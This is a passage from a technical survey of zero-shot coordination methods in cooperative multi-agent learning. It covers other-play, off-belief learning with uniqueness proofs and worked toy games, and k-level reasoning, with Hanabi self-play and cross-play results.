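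They still see uses for tie-breaking. A central authority could issue one scoring rule to designers who can't train their agents together. Designers might also share a natural bias, such as a preference for simple behaviour, and "repeat" seems simpler than "switch". But by Goyal and Janssen's argument, such a shared bias is one of the conventions that must already be in place.

Another possible rule is to keep whichever policy training finds most often. This would be useless in the two-stage game, where the split was almost even. Where it does work, the choice could reflect the training algorithm's biases as much as the task.

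### When every candidate is arbitrary

A better scoring rule can't help if none of the tied policies is sensible, and Treutlein and colleagues designed the asymmetric lever game as an example. Two players have three levers each and play three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, they earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the last round, they earn 1 if player 1 pulls lever 3, whatever player 2 does.

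The last round needs no coordination, but it makes the players distinguishable. After a miss in round one, they can follow a rule such as "player 2 moves to the other lever and player 1 stays", which guarantees a match in round two. The expected return is then 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A rule in which player 1 moves and player 2 stays is just as good. The players must also choose between repeating and switching after a match, so four policies tie for best.

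Training produced all four, in 43.75%, 20.94%, 19.38% and 15.94% of runs. Player 2 was the one to move after a miss in about 60% of runs. If two agents follow different rules about who moves, either both move or both stay, so they miss again.

Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of who moves arbitrary. The players have different roles, but nothing in the task determines which role should move and which should stay. They would prefer both players to choose at random after a miss, as the players do in the two-stage game. Combined with "repeat" after a match, that policy scores 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Because 1.5 is less than 2, other-play rules the policy out before tie-breaking, and no optimal solution to the label-free problem can produce it.

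The preference for random choice is hard to defend on expected score alone. If designers are equally likely to adopt either rule about who moves, their agents match half the time after a miss, the same as with random choice. If the designers can settle the tie, random choice lowers their agents' expected score by half a point. The case for random choice depends on the view that agents shouldn't need an arbitrary agreement, even one that would raise their score.

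### Would another notion of symmetry remove the tie?

Choosing between equally stable outcomes is an old problem in game theory called equilibrium selection. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten offered a general solution in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, and required that it not depend on how anyone labels the game. Their theory also covers players who prefer different outcomes. Treutlein and colleagues note that the solution is infeasible to compute for large games, and that its symmetries don't apply well to tasks with several rounds.

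Harsanyi and Selten's framework splits each player into separate decision-makers, one for every history the player might face. A symmetry can then relabel the levers in round two without relabeling those in round one. The players can no longer use the lever they both pulled in round one to coordinate in round two, so they have to choose at random again.

This is a real loss in the two-round game with ten levers, where any two designers could have found the plan of repeating after a match. Random play matches one time in ten, so it earns an average of −0.8 per round and −1.6 in total. Other-play earns −0.7, because its agents repeat after a match and, after a miss, choose between the two levers already pulled. In the game with two levers, the extra symmetries would remove the tie between repeating and switching, but every pair would then earn 0 on average, which is no better than other-play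 with its runs split evenly.

Treutlein and colleagues ask whether a "Goldilocks" concept of symmetry exists, with enough symmetries to prevent ties but few enough to leave room for coordination. Muglich and colleagues later proposed a wider class of symmetries, but it still consists of relabellings of actions and observations, and they leave broader classes to future work. Among economists, the definition that Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) built on Harsanyi and Selten's work leads to different predictions from Haller and Crawford's. Designers who agree to "respect the symmetries" may therefore still need to agree on which definition of symmetry to use.

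### Shared ideas, separate code

Treutlein and colleagues' own answer was to let designers share only high-level ideas, not labels, seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own program and trains an agent on a task drawn at random from a range. Wolski and colleagues later came closer to this setting by testing other-play with varied code.

The new limits rule out the random scoring network, because networks with separately chosen weights would rank the policies differently. They could still allow a principle such as "repeat what worked". Designers who consider a range of tasks also have a reason to prefer this principle, since repeating works with any number of levers and switching works only with two.

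The revised problem has no straightforward formal definition because the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Without such a definition, researchers can't prove that an algorithm is optimal for the revised problem, whereas they could prove that tie-breaking was optimal for the label-free problem.

Treutlein and colleagues trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, partly so that different runs would all learn to choose uniformly at random wherever the choice didn't affect the score. They tried four weights for the bonus and kept 0.5, the highest that still allowed fast training. This is a borderline case, because designers may presumably share the idea of rewarding randomness but may not pick the same weight.

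## Off-belief learning: read past actions as if they were random

Other-play has no effect on a convention that treats all colours alike, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". Bob learns this convention because Alice follows it throughout training, so her hint predicts what he holds. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, removes that evidence by training Bob to act as if every past move had come from a fixed reference policy, usually one that moves at random. A random hint carries no message about the fifth card, so Bob doesn't learn to play it, and Alice gains nothing by following the convention.

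Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries. Unlike other-play, which can leave ties between policies, it should also lead every run to the same policy.

### A random past and a competent future

Off-belief learning takes a reference policy, π₀, and a temperature, T, and produces a new policy, π₁. The subscripts number the policies. Hu and colleagues define what π₁ does on player i's turn, given that player's history, τⁱ, in three steps.

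1. *Form a belief about the past.* List every full history τ, including the hidden facts, that fits what player i has seen. Work out how likely each one is if all players have followed π₀ so far. Call this belief B₀(τ | τⁱ).
2. *Value each action.* Assume that all players will follow π₁ from the next move on. The value of action a is its immediate reward plus the expected return afterwards, averaged over the belief:

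   Q(a | τⁱ) = the average of R(s, a) + V₁(τ′), with τ drawn from B₀(τ | τⁱ)

   Here s is the current state in τ, τ′ is the full history one move later, and V₁(τ′) is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from there.
3. *Turn the values into probabilities.* The policy is a softmax, which gives better actions a higher probability:

   π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T) / the sum of exp(Q(b | τⁱ)/T) over all legal actions b

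An action worth T points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. When T is close to zero, the player almost always takes the best action.

Off-belief learning treats past actions as if they came from π₀ and future actions as if they will come from π₁. When Alice considers a hint, she can expect Bob to respond competently, because his next move will come from π₁. But he will interpret her hint as if π₀ had given it, so she can only help him with information that is useful whatever her reasons for giving it.

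When two π₁ agents play together, their belief about the past is wrong because it treats earlier moves as random, when π₁ chose them. Designers accept some inaccuracy so that every training run produces the same belief.

### The cat-and-dog game, worked backwards

In the cat-and-dog game, using the light scores 0, removing the barrier loses 5 points, and ending the game earns 1. Bob gets +10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for declining to guess. Let π₀ be random and T be close to zero. Bob moves last, so we start with him.

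If the light is on, Bob assumes that Alice turned it on at random, which she would do as often for a cat as for a dog. He gives each animal a probability of ½, so he expects a guess to earn ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. He declines to guess and takes 0.5, and does the same if the light is off. If the barrier is gone, he sees the pet, guesses correctly and earns 10.

Alice can now compare her options. The last column shows what each would be worth if Bob moved at random, which matters for an older method discussed below.

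| Alice's action | Bob's reply under π₁ | Value with that reply | Value with a random Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | Declines | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Light off | Declines | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | Guesses correctly | −5 + 10 = 5 | −5 + 0.17 = −4.83 |
| End the game | None | 1 | 1 |

Alice removes the barrier, and by the same calculation she would do so for any penalty below 9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with ten runs, the agents scored 5 both with their training partners and with partners from other runs. Forkel and colleagues later changed the penalty to test a rival method.

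In self-play, Bob's interpretation of the light and Alice's use of it depend on each other. If she turns it on for cats, he should guess "cat", and if he guesses "cat", she should turn it on for cats. The same reasoning supports the opposite code equally well. Off-belief learning removes this circularity because Bob's interpretation depends only on π₀, which stays fixed while Alice learns.

Agents trained with a random past can still communicate. Alice gives up 5 points to remove the barrier only because Bob will then know what she knows. Hu and colleagues call this grounded signalling. Cui, Hu and colleagues write in *Off-Team Learning* that such agents have no incentive to communicate private information, which is true of the light but not of the barrier.

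### A random past is not a random partner

Off-belief learning resembles an older idea from behavioural game theory, the cognitive hierarchy. Players at level 0 don't think strategically and may move at random. Players at each higher level choose the best response to a mix of the levels below. In a variant called k-level reasoning, players respond only to the level immediately below. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) adapted this variant to large games.

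At level 1, Bob behaves the same way in a cognitive hierarchy as in off-belief learning. He assumes that Alice moved at random, so he ignores the light and guesses correctly if he sees the pet. Alice behaves differently because she now expects Bob to move at random too. If Bob picks each of his three options a third of the time, he earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17 points, even when he can see the pet. Alice would give up 5 points to inform someone who won't use the information, so she ends the game for 1 point, as Hu and colleagues' level-1 hierarchy agents did.

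At higher levels, their hierarchy agents adopted arbitrary light codes without learning to remove the barrier. Exact best responses can do better. A level-2 Alice who expects to meet only the level-1 Bob removes the barrier and earns 5, because he guesses correctly when he sees the pet. If she thinks Bob is equally likely to be random or at level 1, removing the barrier is worth only −5 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.17 ≈ 0.08, so she ends the game again.

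The codes could arise from positions that the level below never reaches. A level-2 Bob who expects only the level-1 Alice thinks she will always end the game without using the light, so nothing determines how he should respond to it. If he happens to respond to "on" with "cat", an Alice at the next level can use that arbitrary response as a code.

Hu and colleagues also compare off-belief learning with a cognitive hierarchy in turn-based games where nothing is hidden. Players can see the current state, so wrong assumptions about past moves do no harm. Off-belief learning finds the optimal policy at level 1, while a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves.

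### Why every run should reach the same policy

Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any T above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The values that determine π₁ depend on π₁ itself, but only on what it does later in the game, so we can work backwards from the end.

1. Once the game is over, there is nothing left to earn, so the value of every finished history is 0.
2. Take any earlier history τⁱ, and suppose we already know what π₁ does after every longer history. The rules and π₀ determine the belief about the past. The rules and the known part of π₁ determine what each action will lead to. Each action therefore has exactly one value.
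3. The softmax turns these values into exactly one set of probabilities, so we now know what π₁ does after τⁱ too.

Repeating the last two steps takes us back to the first move. The same argument fails for self-play at step 2, because the belief about the past depends on what the policy did after shorter histories, which the backward calculation hasn't reached yet.

If every designer computes π₁ exactly, they all get the same policy and XP equals SP. The proof requires the game to have a maximum length, because otherwise there might be no last move to start from. It also requires players to move one at a time. If two players move simultaneously, the value of each player's action depends on the other's action, and neither choice comes later.

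At temperature T = 0, the rule would be to take the best action, which is ambiguous if two actions tie. Different runs could break the tie differently, which might change the values of earlier moves. At any T above zero, tied actions get equal probability. In the cat-and-dog game with T = 1, Alice removes the barrier about 97% of the time and ends the game about 2% of the time. She uses each light setting about 0.8% of the time, whichever pet she sees, so even these rare mistakes don't reveal the pet.

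The policy is unique only for a given T. At T = 10, Bob makes so many mistakes that he earns only 5.8 points on average after seeing the pet. Removing the barrier is then worth 0.8 points, and ending the game becomes Alice's most likely move. Designers therefore have to agree on T or keep it low enough that small differences don't matter.

Choosing worse actions some of the time also loses points. Hu and colleagues put the loss at no more than T/e per decision, or about 0.37T, but it can be larger when there are more than two actions. If two of three actions are worth 1.5T less than the best one, the softmax loses 0.46T. The loss is never more than T times the natural logarithm of the number of actions, which is enough to support their main conclusion that π₁ scores at least as well in self-play as π₀, apart from a loss that disappears as T approaches zero. The argument replaces π₀ with π₁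 one move at a time, starting from the end. At each replacement, all the earlier moves still come from π₀, so the player's belief is correct and the new choice can't be worse, apart from the softmax loss.

**The reference policy.** The belief B₀ is undefined after a history that π₀ could never produce. A π₀ that picks at random among all legal actions avoids this problem. Any π₁ with T above zero also avoids it, because a softmax gives every legal action some probability. π₁ can therefore serve as the reference policy for another level.

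### When both players move at once

Suppose Alice and Bob each pull one of two levers at the same moment and score 1 if they match. There is no past to interpret, so π₀ has no influence. If Bob pulls lever 1 with probability q, lever 1 is worth q to Alice and lever 2 is worth 1 − q. The softmax makes her pull lever 1 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2q)/T)).

Bob's formula is the same with p and q exchanged. If T is at least 0.5, the only solution is for both to choose at random. Below 0.5 there are two more solutions. At T = 0.2, for instance, both players pull lever 1 about 99.3% of the time in one, and both pull lever 2 that often in the other. Different runs can reach different solutions, as in self-play.

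In Hu and colleagues' fix, the players move in turn. Say Alice goes first and Bob can't see her move. He assumes she moved at random, so both levers are worth ½ to him and he picks at random. Both levers are then worth ½ to Alice too. The policy is now unique, but the players match only half the time.

In other games, the order changes the policy, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose both players receive these points:

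| | Bob pulls lever 1 | Bob pulls lever 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pulls lever 1** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alice pulls lever 2** | 2 | 3 |

Let T be close to zero. If Alice goes first, Bob assumes that she moved at random. Lever 1 then gives him 3 points on average and lever 2 gives him 1.5, so he pulls lever 1. Alice expects this and pulls lever 1 too, and they score 4. If Bob goes first, Alice assumes that he moved at random. Lever 1 then gives her 2 points on average and lever 2 gives her 2.5, so she pulls lever 2. Bob expects this and pulls lever 2 too, and they score 3.

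With a fixed order, every training run reaches the same answer. But if one designer trains Alice with the first order and another trains Bob with the second, she pulls lever 1, he pulls lever 2, and they score 0. The designers need to agree on the order in advance, because the original game doesn't specify one.

### Why random moves leave only grounded information

A player can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a full history τ is, given what they have seen. The probability is proportional to three factors multiplied together:

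P(τ) × the chance of player i's observations in τ × the chance that π₀ would choose the partner's past actions in τ

The first factor covers chance events such as the deal, and the second covers what the rules reveal. Only the third depends on why the partner acted. Suppose π₀ chooses action a with a fixed probability f(a), whatever the partner privately knows. Player i has seen the partner's actions, so these are the same in every τ that fits player i's history, and so is the third factor. It therefore cancels when we divide by the total over all possible histories to make the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves the grounded belief, which uses the observations but not the partner's reasons.

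In the earlier Hanabi example, Bob therefore still knows that the hinted card is green. But if Alice picks hints at random, her choice of a colour hint over a rank hint doesn't reveal whether the card is playable, so he still puts the chance that it is at three in ten.

Hu and colleagues prove that any π₀ that ignores private information leads to an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero. In the cat-and-dog game, π₀ could turn the light on nine times in ten without changing the result, as long as it did so equally often for cats and dogs. This removes a choice that might otherwise have been arbitrary. The result of a cognitive hierarchy does depend on the choice of level 0, because level 0 also determines how players expect their partners to act in the future.

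Hanabi meets the condition only approximately. As Cui and colleagues note in their k-level paper, a player can't hint a colour or rank missing from the partner's hand. The number of legal moves therefore depends on cards the partner can't see. Suppose a hint tells Bob that exactly one of his cards is green. If his hand contains all five colours and all five ranks, Alice had ten possible hints, five plays and five discards, so a random Alice would give this hint once in 20 moves. If the green card is a 1 and his other four cards are two red 1s and two red 2s, she had only four possible hints, and the chance rises to one in 14. Bob's belief therefore shifts slightly towards the less varied hand. This makes the policy a little less grounded, but it doesn't cause disagreement between runs because the shift is the same in each one.

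Trained level-1 agents in Hanabi behave much as the theory predicts. Hu and colleagues found that the agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about another 28%, the agents knew only the rank, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

Fukushima and Puphal test this more exactly by comparing actual and predicted failure rates. Level-1 agents failed only 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted, or 1.22 points less often when partners came from different runs. The difference was 21.68 points for level-5 agents and 26.16 points for people.

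The same data suggest that agents lose useful information by ignoring their partner's reasons. When level-1 agents played a newly drawn card they had received no hint about, they failed about 14 percentage points more often than predicted, compared with about 10 points for older cards without hints. These plays made up roughly 4% of the total. The extra failures probably occurred because a competent partner tends to point out playable cards, so a card without a hint is less likely to be playable, and a grounded agent doesn't take this into account.

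The loss can be much larger in a game where players can communicate only through signals that don't directly affect the score, known as cheap talk. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested one such game in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*. Two players each have five cards, marked with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C, and both can see all ten. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint, and the partner then guesses the target. People tend to show a card that resembles the target, and ten students who played with each other succeeded 75% of the time.

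Level-1 agents succeeded 29% of the time with their own partners and 27% with others, about the same as random guessing (28%). The rules don't connect the shown card to the target, so a grounded guesser ignores it, and the player giving hints has no reason to prefer one over another. A second level of training left scores at 28%, because level-2 agents interpret hints as level-1 choices, which are random and so carry no information.

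### Learning from games that didn't happen

In a small game, a program can apply the definition directly by calculating the beliefs and values for every history, from the last move back to the first. Hanabi has far too many histories for this. One alternative is to follow π₀ up to some point in each game, switch to π₁, and train only on the move where the switch happens. The program doesn't need to calculate beliefs because π₀ actually played the earlier moves. Hu and colleagues say that this method converges to the right policy if the program stores a separate value for each history and π₀ tries every action. But the method wastes most of its games, because random players rarely reach the positions that good players do.

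Their scalable version lets π₁ play whole games but changes the hidden cards before it learns from a move.

1. Random agents play many games. From these, a neural network called the belief model learns to predict a player's own hand from that player's history, one card at a time.
2. Agents following the current version of π₁ play a real game. At some point it is Alice's turn and she chooses an action.
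3. The belief model draws a hand that Alice might be holding if all the past moves had been random. Alice can't see her own cards, so the imagined game looks the same to her as the real one.
4. The program carries out Alice's action in the imagined game. Bob sees her imagined hand and replies using π₁.
5. The program adds up the rewards from these two moves and the estimated value of Alice's best action on her next turn. The total is the learning target, and the program moves its estimate for Alice's original action towards it.

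The real game then continues with the real cards. Hu and colleagues call the imagined moves a fictitious transition.

Suppose π₁ starts hinting "green" early in the game only when the green card is playable. Playing that card nearly always works in the real games, so an ordinary learner would soon adopt the convention. But in the imagined games, the belief model replaces the hinted card with a green card drawn as if the hint had been random, and playing it fails about seven times in ten. The learning target includes those failures, so agents don't learn to rely on the hint.

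Hu and colleagues point out that simply giving an ordinary learner the calculated grounded belief as an extra input would not stop the agents from developing conventions, and the belief would lose its meaning. In the cat-and-dog game, Bob's extra input would be "50% cat" whether the light was on or off. He would still see the light and earn 10 points in training by following Alice's code, so he would learn to ignore the extra input.

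Hiding Alice's actions and showing Bob only the grounded belief wouldn't solve the problem in a game like Hanabi. Different hints produce different beliefs, so the agents could still use the beliefs as signals. One belief might come to mean "play your fifth card". To stop this, the program has to change the outcomes the agents learn from, and it does so by using the imagined hands.

The uniqueness proof doesn't fully cover the scalable version. The Hanabi program chooses the action with the highest estimated value instead of using a softmax, which corresponds to T = 0, and its networks only approximate the true beliefs and values. The belief model has particular difficulty at level 1 because it learns from random games, which score close to zero, but then has to interpret games between agents that score about 20.

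In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues measured the effect in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, and turned off the check that normally rejects imagined hands that contradict what the players know. The belief model produced a valid hand only about 83% of the time. They then trained the model partly on examples built from positions in π₁'s games. For each position, the program drew an imagined hand, moved the imagined game forward by one random move, and used the result as a training example. After this training, the model produced valid hands more than 99.5% of the time. The level-1 XP rose from 16.71 to 21.15, and the gap between SP and XP fell from 1.56% of SP to 0.09%. Most of the remaining disagreement between runs in this test therefore came from errors in the belief model.

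The method also needs a simulator that can start from an imagined state and play on. Cui and colleagues contrast this requirement with their k-level method, which learns from ordinary play. A computer can easily replace the cards in a game of Hanabi, but a robot learning in the real world can't change the hidden facts around it and retry the same action.

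## Higher levels: how conventions are added in a fixed order

A level-1 agent ignores what its partner's choices could reveal. This makes it predictable to partners it hasn't trained with, but it loses points in Hanabi, where hints are scarce and a competent partner chooses them for a reason. Hu and colleagues recover some of this information by applying off-belief learning again, with the level-1 policy as the new reference policy.

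### The level below becomes the assumed past

At level 2, agents interpret past moves as if level-1 players had made them, and expect everyone to follow π₂ from now on. Level 3 does the same with π₂ as the reference policy, and so on. In Hanabi, the program first trains a new belief model on games between agents from the level below. It then trains the new policy on imagined hands drawn from that model. To save time, each network starts with the weights of the corresponding network from the previous level.

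The uniqueness proof applies at every level, so π₀ and T also determine π₂, π₃ and all later policies. Meanings are added in a fixed order because level 2 can use only what level-1 behaviour reveals, and level 3 only what level-2 behaviour reveals. In self-play, all the meanings develop together, and any of them may depend on chance.

Hu and colleagues compare their levels to the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of human communication. It starts with a listener who takes every statement literally, then adds speakers and listeners who reason about the level below.

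### What Alice didn't say

Suppose Alice says "this card is green" before anyone has played a card. A level-1 Bob thinks the card has a three in ten chance of being playable. A level-2 Bob also considers when a level-1 Alice would say "green".

Hu and colleagues found that level-1 agents hint a card's colour in some situations and its rank in others. They start with whichever hint makes it more likely, based only on public information, that the partner has a playable card. Every 1 is playable at the start of the game, so the better hint for a green 1 is "1". If an agent hints "green" instead, that suggests the card is not a 1.

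To put numbers on this, suppose a level-1 Alice says "green" 2% of the time when the card is a green 1 and 10% of the time when it is any other green card. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the card is playable falls from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 8%.

Later in the game, colour may be the better hint. If the green stack has reached 4 and all the spare green cards are in the discard pile, Bob can deduce from "green" that he holds the green 5, while "5" could leave him with five possible cards. So if Alice says "5", a level-2 Bob infers that he probably holds one of the other 5s and should keep it.

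A level-2 Bob can also infer that a card without a hint is less likely to be playable. Level-1 agents don't make this inference, and late in the game, when few hint tokens remain and there are lives to spare, they sometimes risk playing a card they know nothing about.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) paired level-1 agents with level-5 partners to measure the harm from mismatched levels. When the level-1 agents played cards that no hint had pointed out, they failed 19.5 percentage points more often than expected from the literal content of the hints, though such plays made up only 4% of the total.

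More complicated inferences can build on these. If Bob has been told about a playable card and doesn't play it, Alice may conclude that he has a more urgent move.

### Two guarantees and their limits

Hu and colleagues' guarantee for level 1 holds at every level. Each one scores at least as well in self-play as the one below, apart from a small loss:

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) − t_max · T/e

Here t_max is the maximum number of moves in a game, and T/e is the paper's bound on the softmax loss per move. With more than two actions, T times the natural logarithm of the number of actions has to replace it. In a Hanabi game with 80 moves, 20 possible actions and T = 0.01, the published formula allows a loss of 0.29 points per level and the corrected one allows 2.4. In exact runs SP equals XP, so the guarantee also covers play between independently trained agents.

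The other result concerns a fixed point, which is a policy that off-belief learning returns unchanged when it is used as the reference policy. At a fixed point, the assumption about the past is true because the partner has been following the reference policy, so the players' beliefs are correct and their actions are close to the best available given those beliefs. Hu and colleagues show that such a policy is an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone from any point in the game, even one that rarely occurs. The amount is again t_max · T/e, with the same correction.

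A level that is not a fixed point may not be an equilibrium. In Hanabi, for example, a level-1 Bob could do better by learning from the hints Alice chooses not to give.

Hu and colleagues don't prove that the levels reach a fixed point. As the temperature T approaches zero, scores can't fall from one level to the next, and they can't exceed the maximum the game allows, so they must converge. But successive levels could still alternate between policies with equal scores. At higher temperatures, the guarantee allows scores to fall slightly.

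A fixed point may also be far from the best equilibrium. In the cat-and-dog game, a level-1 Alice rarely uses the light, and when she does, her choice doesn't depend on the pet. A level-2 Bob therefore learns nothing from the light and declines to guess, as he did at level 1. Level 2 and every later level are therefore identical to level 1, and the team keeps scoring 5, although both light codes are equilibria worth 10. The agents in Ma and colleagues' card-guessing game were stuck for the same reason.

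### Why exact levels treat all colours alike

Hu and colleagues state without proof that off-belief learning avoids breaking symmetries if the reference policy is suitable. Their uniqueness theorem can be used to prove this. Let F(π) be the policy that off-belief learning produces from the reference policy π, with T fixed.

1. Take any symmetry φ of the task and relabel everything, including the reference policy, which becomes φ(π₀). The rules stay the same, so the belief in φ(τ) after φ(τⁱ) equals the original belief in τ after τⁱ. Action φ(a) likewise has the value that a had before.
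2. The relabelled policy φ(π₁) therefore meets the definition of off-belief learning for the reference policy φ(π₀). Only one policy can meet it, so F(φ(π₀)) = φ(π₁).
3. If π₀ is symmetric, then φ(π₀) = π₀. The left side becomes F(π₀), which is π₁, so π₁ = φ(π₁).
4. Since π₁ is symmetric too, the same argument applies to π₂ and every later level.

A policy that picks uniformly among the legal moves is symmetric, because relabelling turns legal moves into legal moves. The policy that exact off-belief learning derives from it in Hanabi therefore cannot treat red differently from blue, even though the algorithm isn't given a list of colour permutations. The learned policy's other-play value also equals its self-play value.

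The proof depends on π₀ being symmetric. Suppose π₀ in the cat-and-dog game is slightly biased, so that the animal is a cat 55% of the time when the light is on and a dog 55% of the time when it is off. Guessing "cat" when the light is on then earns Bob 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 point on average, more than the 0.5 he gets for declining. So Bob guesses according to the light, Alice uses the same code, and every run scores 10. This policy doesn't depend on the random seed, but a designer who gave π₀ the opposite bias would get the opposite code.

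### Four levels of Hanabi in 2021

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five seeds for the two-player game and ten for the three-player game. In the three-player XP games, each agent came from a different run.

| Level | SP, two players | XP, two players | SP, three players | XP, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
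| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

Most of the improvement came at level 2, which raised two-player XP by 2.39 points. Levels 3 and 4 added only 0.44 and 0.08. For comparison, the researchers trained other-play agents with the same network design, plus the auxiliary task from the earlier experiments. Their two-player SP was slightly higher, at 24.14, but their XP was only 21.77 with two players and 17.36 with three.

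The gap between self-play (SP) and cross-play (XP) scores grew at every level, from 0.07 points to 0.34 in the two-player game. In theory the gap should be zero at every level, so the training runs diverged more at higher levels.

Agents at higher levels relied less on information from the rules. At level 1, players knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played, and this share fell as the levels rose. The level-4 agents were the most similar to a bot trained on human games in how they decided which cards to play.

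Fukushima and colleagues measured the change more precisely on agents that Hu and colleagues had released, including agents from a fifth level that the 2021 paper didn't report. The table compares the failures predicted from the literal content of the hints with the actual failures.

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
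| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

Agents at higher levels played cards that seemed riskier, but their plays failed less than half as often as those of the level-1 agents. Each row comes from one trained agent playing with a copy of itself, so the figures don't measure whether agents from other runs would have understood the same signals. The cross-play (XP) scores suggest that they mostly would.

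### How a small error becomes a code

Although level 2 should be identical to level 1 in the cat-and-dog game, Hu and colleagues found that their runs began to diverge at higher levels. They explain that some situations rarely occur in training and that each level amplifies the noise from the one below.

Let T be close to zero. A level-2 Bob should decline to guess when the light is on only if he puts the chance of a cat between 47.5% and 52.5%, because outside that range guessing earns more than 0.5. He has to estimate the chance from level-1 games in which Alice turned the light on, which she rarely does. Even with 400 such games, the share of cats would fall outside the range about three times in ten by luck alone.

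Suppose the sample contains too many cats, so Bob guesses "cat" when the light is on. When Alice sees a cat, she can now earn 10 by switching on the light instead of 5 by removing the barrier. She chooses the light, and level 3 learns from games in which the light actually means a cat. In another run, the sample may contain too many dogs.

Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or more regularisation, which means extra constraints that discourage a network from fitting noise. In this game, a moderately higher temperature isn't enough. At T = 1, suppose Bob's belief after "on" is 50.1% cat instead of 50%, and everything else is exact:

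- At level 2, Bob guesses "cat" slightly more often than "dog", so Alice turns the light on slightly more often for cats. The correct belief about her new policy is now 55.5% cat.
- At level 3, Bob guesses "cat" about 60% of the time. When Alice sees a cat, the light is worth about 5.5 points to her and removing the barrier is worth 5, so she prefers the light.

The error grows about 55-fold from one level to the next. Small errors die out only if T is above about 8, and at that temperature Alice removes the barrier 28% of the time. The uniqueness theorem still holds, because it assumes every belief is exact, but it doesn't limit how much a small error can change the levels above.

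### Practising with other teams

In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues traced the disagreement in Hanabi to two mismatches between training and use. The first is that the belief model struggles with games from the next level, most of all at level 1 but also at higher levels. In the two-life test, the original method's level-3 agents scored 22.53 in cross-play, 4.43% below their self-play score. Training the belief model on positions from both levels raised the cross-play score to 23.83 and cut the gap to 0.33%.

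The other mismatch affects the policy. Agents train with partners from their own run, so they may play badly in positions that arise only with other partners. Cui and colleagues therefore give one seat to an agent from a neighbouring level in some training games.

With an ordinary learning method, this would teach the agent the guest's conventions. Off-belief learning avoids the problem by replacing the real hidden cards before the agent learns from a move. The guest's play affects which positions the agent practises, but the reference policy still determines how the agent interprets them.

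The table gives XP in standard two-player Hanabi, averaged over five seeds. For the last column, the belief models also trained on games between neighbouring levels.

| Level | Original method | With guest partners | With guest partners and broader belief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.31 | 21.61 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 23.72 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.22 | 24.29 |
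| 5 | 23.99 | 24.24 | 24.30 |

The original method scores higher here than in 2021, partly because Cui and colleagues trained all the levels together. Its XP peaks at level 3 and then drops by about the measurement error. The gap between SP and XP changes more clearly, tripling from 0.41% to 1.28% of SP. These percentages imply that SP rose from about 24.20 to 24.30 while XP fell, so the agents were still improving with their own partners in ways that didn't carry over to others. With both changes, the gap at level 5 was only 0.16%. Cui and colleagues describe their procedures as heuristic approximations that don't converge to the exact solution.

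Forkel and colleagues later got almost the same agreement without guest partners, using a new version of off-belief learning built on PPO. Four seeds trained to level 6 scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play. In the three-player game, level 4 scored 24.48 and 24.47, compared with 23.38 and 23.02 in 2021. Adding levels therefore doesn't have to make runs drift apart as they did in the 2021 experiments.

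The program used 10 billion steps of play for level 1 and 5 billion for each later level, and training a single seed took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor. In the same study, ordinary training with a larger bonus for randomness scored slightly higher, and with two players it took less than a fifth of the computing time.

### K-level reasoning, with every level moving at once

In the k-level method of Cui and colleagues, each agent learns the best response to a partner from the level below. The method doesn't need a simulator that can replace the hidden cards or a list of symmetries.

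Level-1 agents train with a random partner, so their XP in Hanabi is only about 4, compared with nearly 21 for level 1 of off-belief learning. Later levels train with better partners and improve, but the result depends heavily on the training schedule.

In the sequential version, the program trains one level for 24 hours, freezes it and starts the next. In the synchronous version, all five levels start with random networks and train together for 24 hours. A central server regularly sends each level an updated copy of its partner.

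| Level | XP, sequential | XP, synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 21.05 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 22.14 |

Sequential agents learned habits that worked only with their frozen partner. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in about 20% of games with these other agents, compared with 0.4% with its own partner, though the 20% rate varied widely between runs. In more than 90% of these losses, the agent gave a positive value to the card that ended the game and negative values to safe alternatives. Synchronous agents scored 23.47 with their own level-4 partner and 23.16 with others, and lost all their lives in less than 1% of games with either kind of partner.

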